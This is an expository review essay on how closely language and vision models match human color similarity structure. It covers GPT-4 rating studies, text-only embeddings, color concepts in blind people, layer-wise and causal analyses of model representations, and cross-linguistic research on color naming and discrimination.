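OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, so it could have learned about color from both, even though it received only hex codes in the experiment. Its result therefore doesn't show how much a system can learn about color from text alone. GPT-3.5 is the better example of a text-only model, and it matched far fewer colors.

The difference between the two models does not show that images were responsible, because GPT-4 was also more capable and its training text differed in amount and quality. Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing GPT-4's improvement across the senses. If images had made the difference, GPT-4 should have improved most on color. Its correlation exceeded the average of the other two models by 0.15 for color, but also by 0.16 for pitch and taste and 0.14 for consonants, where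 images should help much less. They concluded that richer training on text was the more likely cause.

The argument is reasonable for the broad pattern of similarities among 14 colors, but it may not extend to matching 93 individual colors. In the larger study, GPT-3.5's ratings already had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, yet the model could match few individual colors. Training on images could have supplied the finer distinctions needed for matching without raising the correlation by an unusual amount. To test this, researchers would need to compare two models that differed only in whether their training included images.

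Published color science is another possible source of GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized the human ratings of the 93 colors, since Kawakita and colleagues collected them and first described the experiment in a 2023 preprint. But the internet has general information about color, including color wheel diagrams, lists of named hex codes, instructions for designers, and formulas for converting RGB to CIELAB. A model that combined these sources could give humanlike ratings to colors that no experiment had covered.

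Two people who have never discussed color can still give matching ratings because their eyes work similarly, but GPT-4's ratings could match theirs because its training data included people's descriptions of how colors look. This does not matter if researchers want to predict human ratings, but it makes the match much weaker evidence that a system can arrive at the human structure independently.

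### Color patches and later models

Kawakita and colleagues did not yet have access to image input when they wrote the first version of their study. For the published version, they also showed GPT-4 Vision patches of the colors. Its ratings aligned well with those of neurotypical people, though the matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes.

This result makes it less likely that the match depends on the code appearing in the prompt. Numbers are still involved, since a computer stores a patch as amounts of red, green and blue. The model could also identify the patch's shade and then draw on the same written knowledge as before. The slightly lower rate could mean that the model's image processing loses some fine differences between colors, or that GPT-4 had learned more about the codes than about the patches.

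The GPT-4 in this study dates from March 2023, and GPT-3.5 is older, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have repeated the 93-color alignment with ratings from a model released in 2025 or 2026. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) used Gromov–Wasserstein alignment to compare human color similarity judgments with the internal representations of sixteen neural networks, rather than with ratings. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, 2026) compares people and models through a board game about matching words with colors, rather than through ratings of color pairs.

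Some newer models have judged color differences from patches. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the leading ones of April 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one task, the models saw three patches side by side and chose whether the second or third differed more from the first. Guessing would get half of the 24 questions right. GPT-5.4 answered 22 correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 21, and the weakest model answered 18.

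These scores are hard to compare with GPT-4's matching rate. Twenty-four questions are too few to fill a dissimilarity matrix or to rank the models reliably. Yue and colleagues also took the correct answers from the CIEDE2000 formula and did not test people on the same questions. Human ratings of the 93 colors align poorly with that formula, so people might agree with some of the models' answers that were marked wrong.

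Another task from Yue and colleagues suggests that familiar colors can make a model look better than it is. The models saw a color chart under various kinds of light and estimated each light's color temperature, a measure in kelvins of how warm or cool it looks. The chart was the ColorChecker, a standard set of 24 colors that the models had probably seen many times in training. GPT-5.4's average error was 715 kelvins with the standard colors and 1,417 with 24 random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse with the random colors, but Claude Opus 4.7's error fell from 978 to 752.

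The 93 colors in the alignment study also come from a published set, the Practical Color Co-ordinate System. Anyone repeating the study with a newer model could collect human and model ratings for randomly chosen colors as well. If the matching rate fell sharply for the random colors but the agreement between human groups did not, the model's success with the 93 colors would have depended partly on familiarity with them.

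## How text alone can carry color structure

GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, so its ratings do not show what text alone can supply. Some researchers have looked for color structure in models that learned only from text. Others have tested people blind from birth, who hear and read about colors all their lives without seeing them.

### Color words and their neighbors

People mention red and orange in many of the same contexts, such as descriptions of sunsets and flames, and blue in others. A computer can measure this by counting how often two words occur close together and dividing by how often they would by chance. Suppose "orange" appears in one of every thousand short stretches of text, and so does "sunset". By chance, they would appear together in one stretch in a million. If they appear together in eight in a million, the ratio is 8. The table gives invented ratios for three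 colors.

| Invented ratios | Sunset | Flame | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Orange | 8 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The logarithm of such a ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Replacing each ratio with its natural logarithm gives every color a list of three numbers, which is a simple embedding. In this embedding, red and orange are 0.4 apart and each is 3.9 from blue, even if no sentence in the text compares red with orange.

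Training a language model has a similar effect to filling in this table. "Red" and "orange" are plausible in many of the same gaps, so the model predicts words better if it gives the two words similar embeddings. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the GPT models' sensory judgments partly to associations of this kind, both between words that occur together and between words that share neighbors.

These counts reflect how people use color words, which doesn't always match how the colors look. The words "red" and "green" both occur with "traffic light", "apple" and "Christmas", so a map made from text may put the two colors closer together than people would.

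### Comparing color words with CIELAB

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three text-only models with CIELAB. They took the 18 most common names that 51 people had given to 330 Munsell chips and placed each name at the average CIELAB position of its chips. They extracted the models' embeddings for the same names from the word alone, from sentences found on the web, or from template sentences such as "the skirt is red".

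The study compared the two similarity structures using RSA with Kendall's τ, which measures how often they agree on which of two pairs of colors is more similar. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree half the time. With sentences from the web, the best layer of BERT reached 0.26, meaning they agreed about 63 percent of the time. Shuffling the CIELAB positions removed the correlation. The text-only models had therefore learned a rough version of color similarity.

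Simpler methods did nearly as well. PMI counts reached 0.17, and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, reached 0.23. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models capture the structure markedly better, but BERT's lead over fastText is small for a test with 18 words, especially since its 0.26 comes from its best layer. Their comparison of BERT models of different sizes is more persuasive, because larger models generally produced a better match.

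A second test gave much higher scores. Abdou and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the names people had given each chip, then fitted a linear formula to predict the chips' CIELAB coordinates from those averages. The best score was 0.78, which is the share of the variation the formula explained minus the share it explained when they shuffled the coordinates.

Much of this score probably comes from how people named the chips. If half of them called a chip blue and half called it green, its average embedding lies midway between the embeddings of "blue" and "green". A formula could learn a position for each name and place the chip between them, even if the embeddings were random. Shuffling the coordinates does not test for this, because it also destroys the connection between names and chips. The PMI counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on this test, which is what we would expect if the score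 came mostly from the naming data. RSA gives better evidence about the text.

Abdou and colleagues also examined which color names matched CIELAB best. Names matched less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better if they describe many different nouns. Names that occur more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow" had no advantage. This suggests that the models learned color similarity mainly from how color names are used to describe many different things, and that explicit statements about the colors of things contributed little.

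### Why the hues form a circle

Other researchers have found that language models arrange the months of the year and the hues of the color wheel in circles, and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains these shapes by a regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves that frequency roughly unchanged.

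We can see how this produces a circle with four hues. Suppose the strength of association is 3 between a hue and itself, 1 between neighbors on the hue circle, and 0 between opposites. The embedding method looks for coordinates whose products reproduce these numbers, much as multidimensional scaling did for the ratings of four colors. Apart from a constant that all four hues share, the two strongest patterns in the table are the contrast between red and green and the contrast between yellow and blue, which are equally strong. They give these positions:

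- red (1.2, 0)
- yellow (0, 1.2)
- green (−1.2, 0)
- blue (0, −1.2)

A weaker third pattern separates red and green from yellow and blue. For *n* evenly spaced words, the main coordinates of word number *i* are

(a cos(2πi/n), a sin(2πi/n)),

where *a* depends on how quickly the association fades with distance. The weaker patterns are waves that go up and down two, three or more times around the circle, so they add ripples to it. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, gives an open curve instead.

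Karkada and colleagues proved these results for simple word-embedding models and found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. When they deleted the counts of how often months occur with other months, the embeddings still put the months in the right order around a circle (the researchers left out May, which has other meanings). Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" with August. The structure of color words might also persist if their co-occurrences with each other were deleted, because their co-occurrences with words like "flame" and "ocean" would remain, but the experiments covered only time and geography.

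The symmetry cannot explain all of GPT-4's results, because its match without labels depended on irregularities in the structure. Some of these could come from text, which may describe yellow as bright more often than blue, and others could come from hex codes.

### People blind from birth

In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992), people ranked all pairs of nine hue names by similarity. Multidimensional scaling produced the color circle from the rankings of everyone with any color vision, including color-blind people. The rankings of totally blind people all fell outside the range for people with normal color vision, though some resembled those of color-blind people. An earlier report by the same psychologists covered 14 sighted, 11 color-blind and 6 blind people. In the blind group's map, the names formed a warm cluster and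 a cool cluster, with almost no trace of a circle.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, got a different result with the same nine names and larger groups. She tested 16 college students who had been totally blind since early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at about age 15 on average, and 16 who could see. She asked them to count two colors as similar if they blend into each other. All three groups produced a color circle. The early-blind group's circle differed from the others only in the order of two neighboring pairs, gold and yellow, and purple and violet.

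| Group of 16 | Variation in rankings explained by the group's map | People for whom the map explained over half |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 |
| Blind from about 15 | 72% | 15 |
| Blind from infancy | 44% | 7 |

The early-blind students agreed with one another much less than the sighted ones did. The group's map explained 83 percent of the variation for one early-blind student but only 8 percent for another. With this much disagreement, six people may be too few to reveal a circle, which could explain the earlier result. But the best early-blind individuals had good circles of their own, so averaging alone did not produce the group's circle.

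Early-blind students could have produced a color circle by reciting the colors of the rainbow, and five said they had used such a model. Ten said they had not, and their combined rankings gave just as good a circle. When asked how they had learned about color, the students mostly described conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or about how to dress for sighted people.

More recent work agrees with Marmor. Saysani's doctoral thesis, *How the Blind "See" Colour* (2017), found that people blind from birth arranged basic color names in a pattern close to the color circle and placed more descriptive color terms appropriately. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues studied several kinds of color knowledge in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). According to Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021), Kim and colleagues compared 19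 sighted people with 20 people blind from birth and concluded that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of color through language.

The circles are a less demanding test than the one GPT-4 passed. They include few colors, mostly differing in hue, and the researchers knew which name was which when they compared the maps. Nine names in the right order don't show whether a blind person's similarities share the irregularities of a sighted person's, which an alignment without labels would need to succeed.

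Color-blind people show more directly how much a similarity structure can depend on words. In Shepard and Cooper's study, their similarity judgments formed a full circle when they were given only color names, but the circle collapsed along its red–green dimension when they saw the actual colors. Saysani found the same collapse when he gave colored cards to people with severe red-green deficiency, and the red–green dimension expanded when he printed the color's name on each card. The same person can therefore give two different similarity structures for the same colors, one based more on what she sees and the other more on what she has learned.

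Blind people's knowledge of color differs from sighted people's in other ways. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match musical tones to named colors. Blind participants chose much the same tones as sighted ones, except that they did not distinguish red from green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people, like sighted people, think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use color when sorting them into groups.

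Brain scans suggest that sighted and blind people judge color similarity by different means, even when they give similar answers. Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Regions Involved in Conceptual Retrieval in Sighted and Blind People*, looked for areas that respond less when a color word follows one for a similar color. In visual areas at the back of the brain, they found this effect only in sighted people. In early-blind people, the effect was stronger in temporal regions, which led the researchers to suggest that blind people rely more on a code based on word meanings.

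### What ordinary words leave out

Language seems to convey the general arrangement of colors better than the fine differences. No experiment here tests this for color alone, but Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, tested it for the appearance of materials. They generated 72 images of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these. Sixteen people arranged the images by similarity, then described each one's color, texture and other properties. The arrangements gave one dissimilarity matrix, and a language model's embeddings of the descriptions gave a second.

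The average matrices for sight and words had a correlation of 0.74, and both separated the images into rock-like, soap-like and toy-like groups. But Gromov–Wasserstein alignment matched only 9 of the 72 images (12.5 percent) using the averages, and between one and five for individuals. Most of the errors paired images that looked alike, and the blends were especially hard to match.

Liao and colleagues conclude that words miss visual nuances. The low matching rate is weak evidence for this, because they also matched only 11 images when they aligned the same visual judgments with image embeddings from a model trained on both images and text. Noise in those judgments may have limited both results. When Liao and colleagues predicted each person's visual judgments, adding the image embeddings to that person's own descriptions improved the prediction for all 16 people. This is better evidence,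 because it shows that the images contained relevant information that the descriptions lacked.

Color names have the same limitation, since "pale green" covers many shades. GPT-4 rated exact hex codes, so its success doesn't show that ordinary descriptions contain enough detail to distinguish 93 colors.

Metaphors test whether someone can apply what they know about color in unfamiliar ways. In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) compared color-seeing adults, color-blind adults, painters and GPT. They asked for the colors of abstract concepts and of words with no established color, such as "gricker", a made-up word cited by Savchuk (2025). They also asked what familiar and new metaphors meant. One of the new ones was "It was a very pink party", an example from the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*.

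Color-seeing and color-blind adults gave very similar color associations. GPT's associations were consistent across runs but differed considerably from those of both groups. It also often failed to give coherent answers when asked to reverse its associations or explain new metaphors. Painters were the most likely to explain new metaphors by drawing on experience with color. Nadler and colleagues infer that such experience may be important for reasoning about color metaphors.

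Color-blind people still see colors, though fewer of them, so their similarity to color-seeing people does not show that language is enough. GPT's failures could come from a lack of visual experience or from weaker reasoning in that model. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly people associate concepts with 71 colors correlated strongly with human ratings. But GPT-4 had also learned from images, and predicting ratings for existing concepts is easier than choosing a color for a word nobody has used. The two results are compatible if models are good at predicting people's established associations but worse at extending them.

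### The source of the structure

Ordinary text contains the rough structure of human color similarity because people who see colors write about colored things. That structure therefore comes from their vision and from the objects around them.

Shepard and Cooper suggest that innate structure, language and visual experience all contribute to how people represent colors. A blind person might therefore combine what she hears with an inborn framework for color, so evidence from blind people could not by itself establish that language alone can carry color structure. The early text-only models had no such framework, but they still recovered part of the structure, as did simple word counts.

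It is less clear where the finer structure comes from. Researchers could test this by training the same model on three versions of a large text: one complete, one without hex codes and color science, and one that also lacks every sentence containing two color words. If the last model still arranged the hues in a circle but could no longer match individual shades, the circle would come from ordinary descriptions and the finer detail from technical writing. The result would show what the model had learned from, but not whether it experiences anything.

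## Ratings or internal representations: which is the model's color space?

A language model's ratings of colors may not agree with the distances between its embeddings, so researchers have to decide which to compare with human color space. A model could match people on its ratings but not on its embeddings, or the reverse.

The main argument for using a model's ratings is that the human data are ratings too. If researchers compared a model's embeddings with people's ratings and found a poor match, the mismatch might come from comparing different kinds of data, not from a difference between the color spaces. Ratings are also part of the model's output, while an embedding may contain information that never affects its answers. The main drawback, as with GPT-4's prompt, is that the model's ratings may be predictions of what people would say.

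Embeddings are less open to this objection. Most chatbots use models that process text from left to right, so the embeddings at a word depend only on that word and the text before it. Suppose two prompts begin with the same two hex codes, then one asks how different the colors look to someone with typical color vision and the other asks about someone with red-green deficiency. The embeddings at the codes are identical in every layer. If the ratings differ, the model has produced both sets from the same embeddings, which would be a reason to call the embeddings the model's color space and to treat each set of ratings as one use of it.

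But embeddings contain a lot besides color, such as how the code is spelled. Researchers also have to choose a layer, a prompt, a token (a word or word fragment) and a measure of distance, and each choice can change the result.

### Color structure from layer to layer

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, studied how four fairly small language models represent color: two Llama models, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. They prompted each model with "The description of color given as" followed by a hex code. At every layer, they took the embedding of the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole code.

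They measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles. They then used RSA and Procrustes analysis to compare these distances with human similarity data that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled. Procrustes analysis turns or flips the model's two-dimensional color map to fit the human map as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Both methods match colors by their labels.

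In all four models, the match with people was weak in the early layers, peaked in an intermediate layer and then faded. At the peak, the colors formed a circle much like the human color wheel. Qwen's match recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again, but Singh and Chopra do not explain why. They plot the scores without stating the peak values, so it is hard to compare the models' best layers with GPT-4's ratings.

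Later layers still preserve some kinds of structure. When Singh and Chopra repeated the analysis with emotion words, the match with human ratings stayed fairly stable after its peak.

Using the last token may explain part of the rise and fall. Before the first layer, this token's embedding represents only the final characters of the code. If a model splits codes into pairs of characters, red (#FF0000) and green (#00FF00) start with the same embedding, because both end in 00. The human arrangement can appear only after some layers have mixed in the rest of the code. The last layers prepare a prediction of the next token, which might be a comma or "is" whatever the color, so color could fade from these layers even though the model can still retrieve it from earlier ones. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo,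 2026) found last-token measurements unstable in some models and averaged over all the tokens instead.

The distance measure also affects which colors count as similar. Suppose a layer represents pink as (1, 0), red as (4, 0) and beige as (1, 1). Pink and red point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, while pink and beige are 0.29 apart. By Euclidean distance, however, pink is 3 from red and only 1 from beige. If an embedding's direction reflected hue and its length reflected saturation, the cosine distance between pale and vivid versions of a hue would be 0.

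A model given this prompt can also work with the amounts of red, green and blue in the code. When Singh and Chopra let some models continue the prompt, one continuation for #9B081A was "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", close to the correct figures of about 61, 3 and 10 percent. To establish that a layer contains more than the code's arithmetic, researchers would have to show that it matches people better than plain RGB distance does, a comparison Singh and Chopra do not report.

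With 32 layers, three prompts, two ways of choosing tokens and two distance measures, a researcher has 384 matrices to choose from. The best of them will match the human data partly by luck. Researchers can correct for this by using half of the colors to choose the matrix and the other half to test it.

### Networks that receive images

Studies of image-processing networks avoid the problem of hex codes, but their results also conflict. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023), an early comparison with people's color similarity judgments, found large differences. Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) instead found that distances between embeddings in 26 vision models agreed closely with people's similarity judgments of natural images. Such images differ in shape, texture and subject as well as color, so a network could match those judgments without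 having a humanlike color space.

Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used RSA and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment to compare sixteen networks with people. According to Igali and Shamoi, the results suggest that CLIP comes closest to the fine-grained human structure. CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, so this would suggest that language helps a network develop humanlike color similarities.

Igali and Shamoi tested eleven networks themselves and got a different result. The two networks that best matched human color naming were masked autoencoders, which learn without captions by filling in hidden parts of images. The networks processed pictures of 330 Munsell chips, and Igali and Shamoi compared the cosine distances between embeddings with a model of how people name colors. The naming model's 86 categories are based on a survey of 2,496 people, and a color can belong partly to several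 of them. The better masked autoencoder had a correlation of 0.67 with the naming model, while no other kind of network exceeded 0.58. Controlling for distance in CIELAB widened the gap to 0.47 against 0.28.

The rankings can differ because the two studies measure different things. If one chip is 0.8 red and 0.2 orange, and another is 0.2 red and 0.8 orange, their cosine distance in the naming model is 0.53. An entirely red chip and an entirely orange chip share no category, so their distance is 1. Entirely red and entirely green chips are also 1 apart, although people judge red much more similar to orange than to green. The naming model therefore distinguishes colors near category boundaries but gives little information about how different two clearly distinct colors look. Similarity judgments cover both, and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment depends on large distances as well as small ones,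 so one network could do better near the boundaries and another on the overall layout.

The way researchers present the colors also affects the ranking. Igali and Shamoi showed each chip as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. The smaller of the two original CLIP models ranked ninth of the eleven networks with patches, scoring 0.40, and fourth with spheres, scoring 0.56. The masked autoencoders scored about the same with both.

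CLIP may do worse on patches because it represents color mainly as a property of objects. In photographs, Igali and Shamoi could read the main object's color most accurately from networks trained with captions, and the background's color from masked autoencoders. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP usually identified an object's color correctly, but tended to give the background's color if the object was black, white or gray.

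Igali and Shamoi's main scores also come from different kinds of embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of all parts of the image for the masked autoencoders, but used a single summary embedding for CLIP. Averaging might better preserve the color of a plain surface. But when they used averages for every network and compared them layer by layer, the masked autoencoders still scored highest at nearly every depth. For CLIP and the other networks trained on captions, the match was good in the early layers and gradually worsened in the deeper ones.

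In *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) examined every layer of 21 networks, some of which had learned from language. They concluded that language strengthens weak color distinctions already present without it, rather than creating new categories. If so, training a network on captions could improve its match with a human color structure that reflects color names and worsen its match with one that does not.

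### Does the model use the structure?

A structure is more plausibly the model's color space if the model uses it to produce its answers. Researchers can test this by changing the embeddings and checking whether the answers change.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this with three models that accept images and answer in text. They represented each of six colors by a direction in the space of embeddings. To replace red with blue, they changed every embedding *h* of an image to

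h′ = h − (h · r) r + (h · r) b,

where *r* and *b* are the directions for red and blue, each of length 1. An embedding with 3 units of red loses them and gains 3 units of blue.

Savietto and colleagues made 300 such changes to the embeddings of 60 photographs and asked the models what color the object was. The models named the new color in 84.7 to 95.7 percent of cases when the researchers computed each color's direction by averaging the embeddings of images containing that color and subtracting the average for all images. When they instead took the directions from probes, small classifiers that learn to detect a color from the embeddings, the success rate was 3.7 percent in two of the models and 61.1 percent in the third. A probe can therefore detect color using a direction that has little effect on the model's answers. Similarly, a layer that matches human color space may contain a structure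 that the model does not use.

Savietto and colleagues also found directions for 100 hues, which formed a loop with the greens bunched together. In a separate test, the models were shown 4 to 12 colored squares and had to choose the one most similar to a target. The similarities between the directions predicted how strongly a model favored its answer, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the hue circle. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the model would choose, with accuracy of around 70 percent.

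This suggests that the models use the structure, but the researchers did not change any embeddings in the similarity test. Hue distance is also a weak alternative, since people do not see equal steps around the hue circle as equally different. CIELAB distance would have been a stronger one.

Replacing red with blue shows that the model uses the embeddings to name colors. Testing whether it uses the distances between them requires smaller changes. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a way to make graded changes and tried it on verb bias, the tendency of a verb to occur with one sentence structure more than another. Changing the bias by different amounts shifted the model's preferences between structures. Researchers could adapt the method to color ratings:

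1. Ask a model to rate orange against red and orange against yellow.
2. At one layer, move the embedding of orange a small distance toward red.
3. Use the new distances at that layer to predict how both ratings should change.
4. Ask for the ratings again, and compare the result with an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

If the ratings changed as predicted for many colors, we would no longer have to choose between the ratings and the distances at that layer, because the model would be computing the ratings from those distances. Nobody appears to have published this test for color.

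The test might still not identify a single color space. Each layer computes its embeddings from those of the layer before, so a model could use several layers in which the distances between colors differ. A late layer might also fail the test only because the model had already compared the colors in an earlier layer.

A color structure that controls the model's answer for a photograph of a rose may have less influence when there is a word to read. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the Stroop task, in which the color of a printed word can conflict with the color it names. Changing only the color information succeeded in 37 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the wording. On average, the directions for the text were about twice as long as those for the color.

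An intervention can even have opposite effects in different conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a change to a model's embeddings normally made it answer questions as if they were factual, but after a conversation about chakras, the same change made it answer as if they were not. Researchers therefore need to test a color structure with the same prompt they use to collect the ratings.

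### Availability for report

Another possible criterion is that the model can report the structure. Ratings meet it automatically. Embeddings meet it if the model can put their information into words, and meet it more fully if the model can use that information to answer many different questions. This criterion resembles global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once.

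*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) shows that information can affect one answer without affecting a related one. The researchers gave models an image of a flag, changed the information about the country inside the models, and then asked about either the country or something connected with it, such as its capital. In one example, two kinds of change could both influence the answer about the country, but only one changed the answer about the capital, from Ottawa to Canberra.

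The same could happen with color. A change might make a model call an orange patch red without affecting its similarity ratings for the patch. The model would then be using different information for naming and for rating, and neither set of answers alone would reveal its color space. If a single change consistently altered the name, the ratings and the answers to questions about mixing paints, the case for a single structure behind all three would be much stronger.

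The two criteria, that a model uses a structure and can report it, describe how the model functions. A model could meet both without experiencing color, just as a navigation program can use a map and describe the route without seeing the road. The criteria only help researchers decide which of the model's structures to compare with the human one.

### The same choice in the human brain

Neuroscientists face a similar choice among brain areas. In *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images*, similarity structures in late visual areas correlated with people's judgments of images at 0.36 on average, compared with 0.28 for early visual areas. Both correlations are modest, though noise in brain scans probably lowers them, and the images varied in more than color. Still, the result suggests that the human brain also contains several similarity structures, some closer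 to people's reports than others.

The structure could also depend on the task people are doing. *Cortical Representation of Colors During Hue-Scaling and Color-Categorizing Tasks* (Lin, Takano and colleagues, 2026) studies brain activity while people either judge the hues in a color or sort colors into categories. If the similarity structure in a brain area differed between these tasks, researchers would have to choose a task as well as an area, much as they choose a prompt for a language model.

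Researchers usually settle this question for people by relying on their reports. Fink and colleagues' constraint on brain areas depends on such reports, and so does any test of Lyre's mirroring thesis. Reports can be wrong, because people forget, guess or rely on color names. But they still have authority because people have color experiences and their reports usually depend on those experiences.

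A language model's ratings may only be predictions of human ratings, so they do not have the authority that human ratings have about how colors look. The analogy between embeddings and brain activity does not give embeddings that authority either, because neuroscientists choose among brain areas partly by comparing them with people's reports. Researchers can use a model's ratings to predict its answers, and can look for the embeddings that produce those answers to explain them. Neither the ratings nor the embeddings show how colors look to the model, if colors look any way to it.

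## Which human color space should serve as the reference?

After choosing between a model's ratings and its embeddings, researchers still have to choose the human data to compare it with. Kawakita and colleagues used ratings from native English speakers, and Abdou and colleagues used the CIELAB color space. The choice would matter little if everyone with typical color vision had the same color space regardless of language. Most research on whether color space varies with language is about color names, which are easier to collect than similarity ratings.

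### Color names around the world

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages. They counted a color name as basic if it was a single word, did not name a shade of another color, applied to many kinds of things and came readily to mind. "Blonde" isn't basic because English speakers use it for little besides hair and wood. According to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, Berlin and Kay found that languages have different numbers of basic terms but tend to draw the borders between them in about the same places. They also claimed that languages acquire these terms in a partly fixed order, up to the eleven that English has.

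Other researchers point to languages that divide colors differently. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives the example of Zuni, which has no word for orange and uses its word for yellow for those colors too. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one term covers most of what English speakers call green and blue.

Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield carried out the World Color Survey between 1976 and 1980 to test their claims on more languages. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reports that they interviewed an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrialized societies, and that each speaker named 330 Munsell chips, one at a time. Kay and Terry Regier later analyzed the results statistically and found strong shared tendencies in how languages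 name colors, in both industrialized and non-industrialized societies.

Speakers of the same language also differ in how they name colors. *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* (2019) found that most languages in the survey had a core of widely shared terms and many others that few speakers used, with up to 79 terms in a single language. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) found that many Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had no name for many of the colors tested, and that speakers seldom agreed on the names they did give. The familiar categories still appeared faintly when the researchers analyzed the whole community's answers.

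Names alone don't show how similar colors look. English speakers call both navy and sky blue "blue", but can easily see that they differ. Researchers have tested how quickly people distinguish colors and how similar people judge colors to be, to find out whether language affects more than naming.

### Russian blues

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker ones *siniy*. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this affects how fast people tell blues apart. Participants saw one blue square above two others and chose which of the two was identical to it. The 20 blues ran from light to dark, and the wrong answer was either two steps (near) or four steps (far) from the right one.

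Afterwards, the Russian speakers sorted the blues into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and the English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue. The researchers could then compare trials where the two colors were on opposite sides of that person's boundary with trials where they were on the same side. The 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers in the analysis put the boundary in almost exactly the same place.

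Everyone did the task three times, once with nothing else to do, once while remembering a pattern of shaded squares, and once while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number. The table gives the average response times, in milliseconds, for near colors.

| Second task | Russian, opposite sides | Russian, same side | English, opposite sides | English, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
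| Pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the colors had different Russian names. English speakers showed no reliable advantage, and neither group showed one when the colors were far apart. Rehearsing digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage, but remembering a pattern did not. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers were using words while they decided. If speaking Russian had permanently changed their early visual processing, the advantage should have remained while they rehearsed digits.

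*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) could not reproduce the advantage. The first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 controls at the University of Aberdeen. It used 15 of the 20 blues and showed each pair 40 times instead of the original study's four. The second experiment tested Russian speakers in Moscow, who were faster across the boundary between *goluboy* and green but not across the one between *goluboy* and *siniy*. The *siniy* boundary also shifted when the researchers showed lighter or darker blues more often.

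They suspect that the original advantage came from brightness. Two dark blues are harder to tell apart than two light ones, and pairs of dark blues count as same-side trials. The original Russian participants were also slow overall, which could have magnified the difference. But brightness doesn't easily explain the effect of rehearsing digits. The dark pairs stayed slow, as expected, but among near colors, rehearsing digits slowed the Russian speakers only when the two colors lay on opposite sides.

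The replication has weaknesses too. Most of the Russian speakers in Aberdeen had also grown up speaking a Baltic language or Estonian, only 11 of the 18 controls had English as their first language, and the first experiment did not include the digit task. It remains uncertain whether speaking Russian makes people faster at telling blues apart.

Even a reliable result would be about response speed, which the alignment studies do not measure. Someone could respond 124 milliseconds more slowly to one pair of blues than to another and still rate both pairs as equally different.

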